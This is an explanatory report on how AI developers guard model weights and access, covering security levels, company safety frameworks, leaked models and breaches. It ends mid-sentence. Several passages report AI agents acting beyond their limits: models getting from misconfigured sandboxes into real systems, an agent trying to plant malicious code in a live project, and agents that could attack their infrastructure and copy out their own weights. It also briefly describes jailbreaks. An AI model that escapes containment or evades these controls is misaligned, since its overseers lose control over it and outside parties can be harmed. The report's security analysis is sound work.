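# The track record of AI developers at keeping models and weights under control

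## What does it take to keep an AI model under control?

An AI developer has a model under control when the developer decides who holds a copy of it, who may use it and for what, and which computers it can reach. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish policies on how they maintain this control. Control has become more pressing as models have learned to write software, find security flaws and work unsupervised for long periods. The public record from 2022 to December 2026 contains many failures. Models leaked, intruders got into company systems, and models under test broke into computers outside the test. Judging that record requires knowing what a model physically is, who handles it on its way to the public, and which losses a company can undo.

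### Weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights when it gets something wrong (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). When training ends, the weights contain what the model has learned.

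Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but running an existing one costs very little, so the weights are what a thief would want. According to RAND (2024), an American research institute that interviewed 32 experts on the subject, anyone who wants to reproduce the weights needs data, chips and research know-how. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its units connect, and computing power to run it. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

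A model's weights are stored in a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The new holder can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't see how it is used, and can also change it. A short round of extra training on harmful examples is enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. No one can recall the copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and models, can delete the copies they host. Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual users, but a determined person who has saved the file will still have it.

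Most developers of leading models keep the weights on computers they control or rent, and sell access through an API, an interface that receives a customer's request and returns the model's answer. The customer never receives the weights, and the developer can log requests, close an account, correct a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 publishes the weights for download and gives up all of those powers.

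Some developers publish their models' weights deliberately. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". This report counts the release of weights as a loss of control only when it happens against the developer's wishes.

### From training to public release

Anthropic's Mythos line of models is a convenient example because the company has described most of the stages for it. Over those stages, use of the model expands from some of the staff to the general public, while the number of people who can reach the weights hardly grows.

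Engineers save snapshots of a model during training. Anthropic also kept a "helpful only" version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the line. That version had no safeguards to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Testers need such a version to find out what the model could do if it refused nothing. The company therefore has the least guarded form of a model well before any customer sees the version with safeguards.

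At this point, only some employees can reach the weights. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes three barriers: a second employee must approve each access request, only company-managed devices can log in to the relevant systems, and holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It did not design them to stop hostile states, or insiders who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request it. Some developers train on rented computers, so their weights are also on machines owned by another company, whose staff might be able to reach them.

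The next stage is use inside the company. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, out of concern that the model could damage the company's own infrastructure. Staff got access to an early version on 24 February 2026. Employees mostly use such a model as an agent, which means they give it tools and let it carry out a task over many steps. For example, an engineer asks it to fix a bug, and the model reads the files, edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass. An agent needs access to do this, so at this stage the model itself, as well as people, can reach sensitive systems. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally received "relatively sensitive internal access".

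Some models stay at this stage for a long time or never leave it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had a stronger model and no current plan to release it. A thief can still copy an unreleased model, even though customers cannot misuse it.

Outside testers may get access next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government bodies, to probe for risks such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Testers normally use a model without holding its weights. But the version they use may be more dangerous than the eventual product, because safeguards are often off during cyber evaluations, which test how well a model finds and exploits security flaws. Developers don't always include this stage. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*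 describes a later model that Anthropic did not give to the UK government's testers before release.

Mythos Preview then went only to selected partners. About 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), received it from April 2026 under terms that allowed only defensive security work.

The public got the next model in the line on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two products share one set of weights. Fable 5, which anyone can use, has extra classifiers around it. A classifier is a separate model that checks what goes in or comes out and blocks what the developer has forbidden. When a Fable 5 user asks for help with a cyberattack, a classifier intercepts the request and an older, weaker model answers. Mythos 5, which is for vetted partners, runs without those blocks.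 Because the two products differ only in what surrounds the weights, a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

Releasing a model can also mean that another company holds its weights, since many companies use AI models through a cloud provider instead of the developer. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, a support note from Amazon's cloud division, explains that Amazon runs outside developers' models in dedicated accounts that those developers cannot access. This protects customers' data, but it also makes Amazon partly responsible for the security of the weights.

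### Five ways to lose control

The most obvious way to lose control of a model is for someone to copy its weights. Security staff call the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation exfiltration. Large models take up terabytes, so a defender can make them slow to copy by limiting the connection speed. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was using egress controls, which limit the data or connections that may leave a network, to cap the speed of outgoing data. For example, copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days if the defender caps the speed at 10 megabits per second, which leaves time to notice the theft. The cap does not help when a developer gives the weights to someone who passes them on, which is roughly how Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023.

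Developers can also copy a model through distillation, which is slower but doesn't require access to the weights. They train one model on the outputs of another until it has picked up similar abilities. Ordinary API access is enough if the customer can collect enough answers. Because distillation produces an imitation rather than the original model, it makes sense to count it separately from theft.

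Outsiders or insiders can also get into a company's systems without reaching any weights. They usually need a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system), such as the API key a customer's program uses to identify itself. Anthropic tries to make stolen credentials useless by refusing sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations. An intruder who gets past this may find very valuable information that takes up much less space than a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines research know-how, the techniques that make models cheaper or better to train. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. People can pass it on in conversation, which a cap on network speed can't prevent.

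The third kind of loss is that a model reaches people too early or reaches the wrong people. This can happen without an attacker, as when an employee publishes a file by mistake or sets a permission too broadly. Sometimes a mistake and an attacker are both involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Mythos Preview while it was still restricted. The episode ended as it did because they could use the model but never possessed it.

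Users can also jailbreak a model they are authorized to use, which means getting it to do something its safeguards should prevent. A simple jailbreak presents a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. The weights stay where they are and the user's access is legitimate, but the limits on what the model may be used for fail. Developers no longer promise that their safeguards will stop every jailbreak. Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

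In the fifth and last kind of loss, the model itself acts outside its permitted environment. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems. A typical sandbox contains a copy of some software for the agent to attack and has no internet access. Sandboxes can fail because of ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment at an outside firm. Keeping weights private does not prevent this kind of loss, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out about the intrusion at Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's closed models. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues ask security teams to plan for agents that attack the infrastructure they run on. An agent that did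 so successfully could copy out its own weights, which would turn the fifth kind of loss into the first.

### What a developer can undo

| What happened | What the developer can still do | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the weights | Ask hosting sites to delete copies | Every copy saved elsewhere |
| Someone got into company systems | Shut the intruder out, replace credentials | Whatever the intruder read or copied |
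| A model reached people too early or by mistake | Withdraw it, if it runs behind an API | Downloaded weights; answers already given |
| Users defeated the safeguards | Fix the fault for everyone, if the model runs behind an API | Answers already given; with open weights, any hope of fixing every copy |
| The model acted outside its environment | Stop the run, close the gap | Effects on other people's systems; any data the model sent out |

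A developer can revoke access to a model, but it can't take back information that has got out. Whether the cause was a spy, a careless employee or the model itself matters a good deal for prevention but hardly at all for recovery. Offering a model through an API is therefore valuable even though jailbreaks get through, because most of the failures that result are ones the developer can at least stop.

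Even a reversible loss of control can last a long time, because the developer has to discover it before stopping it. Anthropic cut off the contractors within 90 minutes of learning what they were doing, and nobody took any weights. But the access path had been open for several weeks, Mythos Preview had been reachable through it for about two of those weeks, and the company learned of it from an outside tip.

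### Failure and harm

Many of the recorded incidents did little damage, and some did none that anyone could find. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Control still failed, because the agent had done something on the live internet that nobody had authorised.

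Anthropic (2026) also distinguishes loss of control from harm in a proposal for AI legislation. The proposal's definition of a "critical safety incident" lists the unauthorised exfiltration of a model's weights and resulting harm as separate items, so a theft counts from the day it happens, even if nobody ever misuses the copy. Harm can also occur without a failure of control, as when a fraudster writes scam messages with a model whose weights the developer published on purpose.

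Harmless failures belong in the record because the faults behind them don't depend on how dangerous the model is. A sandbox with an open route to the internet will let out a weak model this year and a stronger one the next. Also, investigators can find harm only where they are able to look. They can search the logs when a model runs on the developer's computers, but they have no logs of what a thief does with stolen weights, so a lack of known harm after a theft is weak evidence that none occurred.

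## What have developers promised about security and containment?

A promise to keep a model secure means little unless the developer names the attacker it expects to stop, because an amateur hacker and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences. RAND's 2024 study provided a scale for comparing such promises, and Anthropic now uses that scale in its policy.

### RAND's five security levels

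RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked its experts how feasible each was for five grades of attacker. It then defined a security level for each grade, SL1 to SL5, with the minimum measures a developer would need. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, software updates |
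| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while in use, four independent layers |
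| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5, the top level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that someone "could plausibly" claim can do so. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that the measures it requires might take, for example, five years to develop and install. It also listed urgent steps that leading developers had not fully carried out, such as cutting the number of people who can access the weights. RAND thought most of these steps were feasible within about a year.

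RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to at most a few dozen people. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND warned against treating the scale as a compliance standard.

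In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for AI data centres. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, calls for a national sprint towards SL5. Developers don't announce which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

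### Anthropic

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers require which protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding security language is in the recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is its name for the safeguards around models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards include classifiers, access controls and security for the model weights. The company's page of policy updates includes its 2024 plans for securing the weights (Anthropic, 2026). An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval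 and use a hardware key, and would receive only temporary access. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It described these plans as non-binding.

Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could automate AI research or stand in for the few specialists able to design new biological weapons. But SL4 appears only among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these unilaterally. For automated AI research, its own plan is to fund ambitious security research projects and to keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. A company could carry out this whole plan and still be well short of SL4.

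Anthropic also recommends that, once models can automate research, developers should be able to stop even a malicious chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes watching for "concerning behavior by insiders", but Anthropic does not promise that this monitoring will be enough.

Anthropic has narrowed its promises several times. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, saying those models did not yet have dangerous capabilities. It also admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed tests.

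Anthropic made the change that matters most for weights on 14 May 2025, the same month it announced its ASL-3 protections. Its security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them one. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it argued that the main danger was sabotage by the models.

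The argument about weapons is incomplete. Having few capable insiders makes theft less likely, but a single insider who posted the weights online would give an unguarded model to the large numbers of people Anthropic was worried about. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND included insider threats in SL3, the middle level of its scale. Anthropic's standard became weaker than SL3 in its treatment of insiders.

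In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a broader commitment with conditional promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under the 2026 version, if Anthropic clearly leads the field in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will match those protections. Otherwise it may go ahead. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will set the pace.

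The research organisation GovAI gave the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the new public risk reports and preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That worry seems fair, because a promise that depends on what competitors do gets weaker when competitors weaken theirs.

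### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI decides for itself what counts as sufficient. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

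The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified what it would do about Critical capabilities. This gap became a practical problem on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Although the pause was a real sacrifice, OpenAI was working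 out its response after the model had arrived, which a framework is meant to settle beforehand.

OpenAI also has a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which has a section on security and lists loss of control among its risk categories. OpenAI (2026) said that the document shows how the company's practices fit Californian and European law, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

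OpenAI made its most specific promises on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out protections for research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the details that outsiders could test. OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research runs, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. OpenAI made these promises after an incident in July showed it that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

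### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Of these developers, Google DeepMind has followed RAND's scale most closely. Its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework matched dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels, rising to roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic a year later, DeepMind presented these levels as recommendations for the field and argued that one developer's security achieves much less if others don't adopt similar measures.

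Meta's framework of the same month has a looser standard. For a model in its highest risk category, Meta promised to stop development, limit access to a small number of experts and guard against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial qualification makes it hard to say what would break the promise. xAI made a more definite claim in August 2025, when it wrote that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

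Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish the weights of leading models, so a promise to guard weights would often cover fewer of their models. RAND leaves published models out of its security scale because "there is no longer value in securing specific copies" once anyone can download one. Whether Chinese developers promise to guard weights remains an open question for the models they keep private, and for other models before they are published.

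### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

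Anthropic scored highest in the study at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study defines containment measures as security controls against theft or a model's own escape, and includes them in a wider category called risk treatment. The median in that category was 21%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is in commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

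A company could make its promise testable by stating the highest probability of a given harm that it would accept, then showing that its protections keep the risk below that figure. Every company in the study scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

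These scores are based on companies' written policies, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. The researchers checked only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's 2026 promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to judge such changes without a changelog. Anthropic publishes a changelog, which is partly why its retreats are unusually easy to list.

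### What auditors can check

Developers write these promises and mostly report on their own compliance, so an independent check would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

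Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest level is the best that current practice offers. Auditors at that level depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The second level requires more confidential access and examines the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, as a company changes its models and software.

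An auditor with enough access could confirm that a developer requires two people to approve access to the weights, and that this rule works on the day of the visit. Certifying that nobody has ever copied the weights would be harder. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers, such as state-backed groups, last for years before anyone discovers them.

Anthropic promises an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not results. The company must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the company's oversight trust asks for one. Voluntary frameworks have little verification or enforcement, and a RAND study that drew on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries concluded that security rules need both to work.

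### The legal duty in Europe

The European Union has turned part of this into law. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify what kind of attacker "adequate" security must withstand or which RAND security level it must meet.

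Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Signatories must also give their safety frameworks, which began as voluntary policies, to the EU's AI Office as evidence of compliance.

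In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) acknowledge that the Code makes extensive cybersecurity demands but doubt that the regulatory system suits agents. Lawmakers wrote the Act assuming that a model has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use. The Act also leaves much to the industry's own standards, and regulators don't have enough of the technical expertise needed to check them.

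California requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. Stelling and colleagues report that companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to make their promises vague.

### Claims specific enough to test

Few events could contradict a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently". The following claims are easier to contradict, though only with events that happened after the company made them.

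- Anthropic has said since May 2025 that it designed its ASL-3 security to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders from stealing weights. A theft by any of them would count against it.
- xAI said in August 2025 that an attacker without state backing could not steal its critical model information.
- Anthropic promises that the classifiers guarding against weapons misuse will remain at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier set of filters against jailbreaks.
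- Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from sabotage or automated research, than any it has already analysed publicly.
- OpenAI has said since November 2026 that it trains models without an internet connection, and that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.
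- OpenAI has also said since November 2026 that it monitors all internal use of models with tools. If another company discovered such a model's intrusion before OpenAI did, that would be evidence that the monitoring had failed.

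## Have models been stolen, leaked or copied?

Since 2022, people have copied private weights against the owner's wishes at least three times, and possibly five. The first was a break-in, and in the next two the weights apparently came from people the developer had trusted with a copy. No public report confirms that an intruder has taken the complete weights of a leading developer's best model, though this depends heavily on what counts as theft. Competitors have also copied models' abilities without taking the weights, by training their own models on those models' answers.

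### The leaks of 2022 to 2024

Anlatan runs NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. Its picture model was a retrained version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could already download, but NovelAI kept its own version private. On 6 October 2022, within days of the picture service opening, an intruder got into the company's code repositories. NovelAI announced the break-in, and the weights were soon circulating as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of the file to each other.

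Hobbyists used the weights to make pictures in NovelAI's style for free, and then to build new models. Anlatan responded slowly compared with how fast the weights spread. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a user's post on Hugging Face, quotes a copyright notice dated 12 November 2022, five weeks after the break-in, in which Anlatan complained to Google about an online notebook that was distributing "leaked checkpoint" files (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights). The post also accuses a popular picture model, Anything V3.0, of infringement. Another user replied that Anlatan had sent the model's uploader no such notice and that nobody should trust throwaway accounts. Many people suspected that Anything V3.0 was derived from the leaked weights, but this is hard to prove.

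Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA without any reported break-in. It announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Those researchers received the complete files. On 3 March, about a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly by torrent. One person filed a request to add the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta did not publicly name the leaker. It said it still aimed to share such models with researchers, who could help evaluate them.

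Within about ten days, programmers had a compressed version of LLaMA running on ordinary laptops. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that people with bad intentions would use the leaked copy while careful researchers would respect Meta's rights and wait. A team at Stanford, for instance, had trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions, but held back its weights while the team talked to Meta. The commentary took the risk of spam, scams and propaganda seriously, but argued that earlier open models had so far done much more good than harm. That was a reasonable view of the models of early 2023, but it is little help in judging a model that can break into company networks.

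The third leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and it attracted attention through 4chan. Users who tried it suspected it came from Mistral, a French developer, and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this. According to VentureBeat, he said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had given the model to a few customers so that they could start work quickly.

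The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that someone had compressed it by storing each weight with fewer digits. It also had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a copy to whoever received it but doesn't stop anyone from using the copy. The model was less obsolete than "old" suggests. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model whose weights Mistral had published. In one test it beat every language model except GPT-4. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might consider giving credit, and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the copy.

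The evidence for the fourth leak is weaker. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan on 22 July 2024. Meta published the weights the next day, as planned. The leak would have given people little advantage. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, which takes 18 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection, so most people who started with the leaked copy would have finished around the time Meta released the official one.

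Still, of all the leaked models, this one was closest to the best of its time. *Llama 3.1-405B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of models, ranks it second of 67 tracked models at release, with the same overall score as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then two months old. If the report is right, someone outside Meta's control had the weights of one of the world's strongest models, and the leak was harmless only because Meta was about to give those weights away. By 2026 the model ranked 169th of 248. Stolen weights lose their commercial value within a couple of years, although a model can still do anything dangerous it could do at release.

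### Customers' weights in the Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI, an American company, runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and trains customised versions, so it holds other businesses' private weights. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials to get into customer accounts.

Fireworks at first said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or training data. On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had reached more than it first thought, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's reconstruction of the timeline. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's list for a limited set of accounts: "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The first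 public word that the breach involved weights came more than a month after its discovery.

"Incomplete" could mean that parts of the files were missing or that the models were still in training. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models as half-finished, which fits the second reading. An unfinished model may still be quite useful. Fireworks' wording also does not make clear whether the intruder copied the weights or only had access to them.

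Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking, so the intruder was probably not after weights. The victim is billed for the stolen use, and investigators at Google have seen such bills exceed $100,000 in a day, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A second intrusion followed on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's source said it exposed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

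The known harm came from the other things Fireworks held. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks had begun to contain the breach, someone used its credentials to read the driving licence details of Uber drivers. The credentials were valid, so Uber's alerts didn't go off. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents, which contained further credentials. On 29 October an attacker used one of these to put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The extension stayed there for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The software company Notion said that intruders might have reached its customers' data. David cautions that although all three companies point to Fireworks, no public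 statement confirms that a single intrusion led to all three incidents.

Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, separated its networks more strictly and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. Fireworks reports that it saw no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. Notion stopped using Fireworks and deleted its data there.

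### Attempts to get weights back

Anlatan and Meta both tried to contain leaked weights with copyright notices. Anlatan complained to Google about a single notebook, and in March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a notice against a tool that downloaded LLaMA. Such notices can't stop a torrent, which has no central host, so anyone can still get the weights as long as a few people keep sharing them.

Leaked weights also change as they spread. Hobbyists often merge two models by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.40 in the leaked model and 0.10 in another, it becomes 0.25 in the merged model. After every weight is averaged this way, the new file may share no numbers with the leaked one but still have many of its abilities. A hosting site that looks for exact copies of a banned file will miss the merged version, as well as any copy that has been trained further. This made the argument over Anything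 V3.0 hard to settle, and it means that a developer may achieve little even if it wins every takedown dispute over its original file.

It is also unclear whether a developer would win in court if an uploader contested a takedown notice, because copyright protects human authorship and weights are the output of an automated process.

None of the owners in these cases regained control of their weights, though Mistral didn't seriously try. In July 2023 Meta gave up on keeping this kind of model private and published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most companies to use it. Meta had other reasons to favour open models, so the leak may have played only a small part in that decision.

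### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, states that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". Taken literally, this is wrong, because an intruder broke into NovelAI in 2022 and private weights got out. The company announced the break-in, and notices complaining about the leaked files were later issued in its owner's name.

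The statement can be defended on a narrower reading. Bengio and colleagues write about general-purpose AI, and they describe the closed models at risk as costing hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. NovelAI's model only generated images, and a small company had made it by retraining another developer's model. Bengio and colleagues also separate theft from leakage in the phrase "theft or leakage", so they can count LLaMA and Miqu as leaks rather than thefts. That distinction matters especially for LLaMA, because its developer, Meta, was by most standards a leading developer in 2023.

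| What counts as a theft | Cases that qualify |
|---|---|
| Anyone obtains or spreads private weights against the owner's wishes | NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu; Llama 3.1 405B if the reports are right; Fireworks if the intruder copied the files |
| An intruder breaks in and takes private weights | NovelAI; Fireworks if the intruder copied the files |
| An intruder breaks in and takes the complete weights of a leading general-purpose model | None publicly confirmed |

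The last row still seems accurate as of December 2026. No leading developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights during the year, and the Fireworks case involves incomplete models that belonged to customers. Developers who cite the absence of confirmed thefts should say that they mean the last row. The first row is closer to what the public would care about, because a model can do the same things whether its new owner got it through a break-in or from a trusted researcher.

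The definition also affects which defences look important. People with permission to hold the files leaked LLaMA and Miqu, so stronger security against intruders would not have prevented those leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly avoid this risk by not giving customers the weights, and nobody has publicly documented a leak of a current flagship model from either company. That is evidence for keeping weights behind an API, but weaker evidence that either company's security would stop a determined thief. The leaks of 2022 to 2024 came to light because somebody posted the files publicly, which a thief who wanted a private advantage would have no reason to do.

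### How distillation works

In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model. It can do this to make its model better at writing software, for example.

1. It writes, say, 100,000 programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher through an API and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if the teacher displays any.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running each program and keeping those that work.
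4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student reads a problem and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that the teacher actually wrote. For a problem x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

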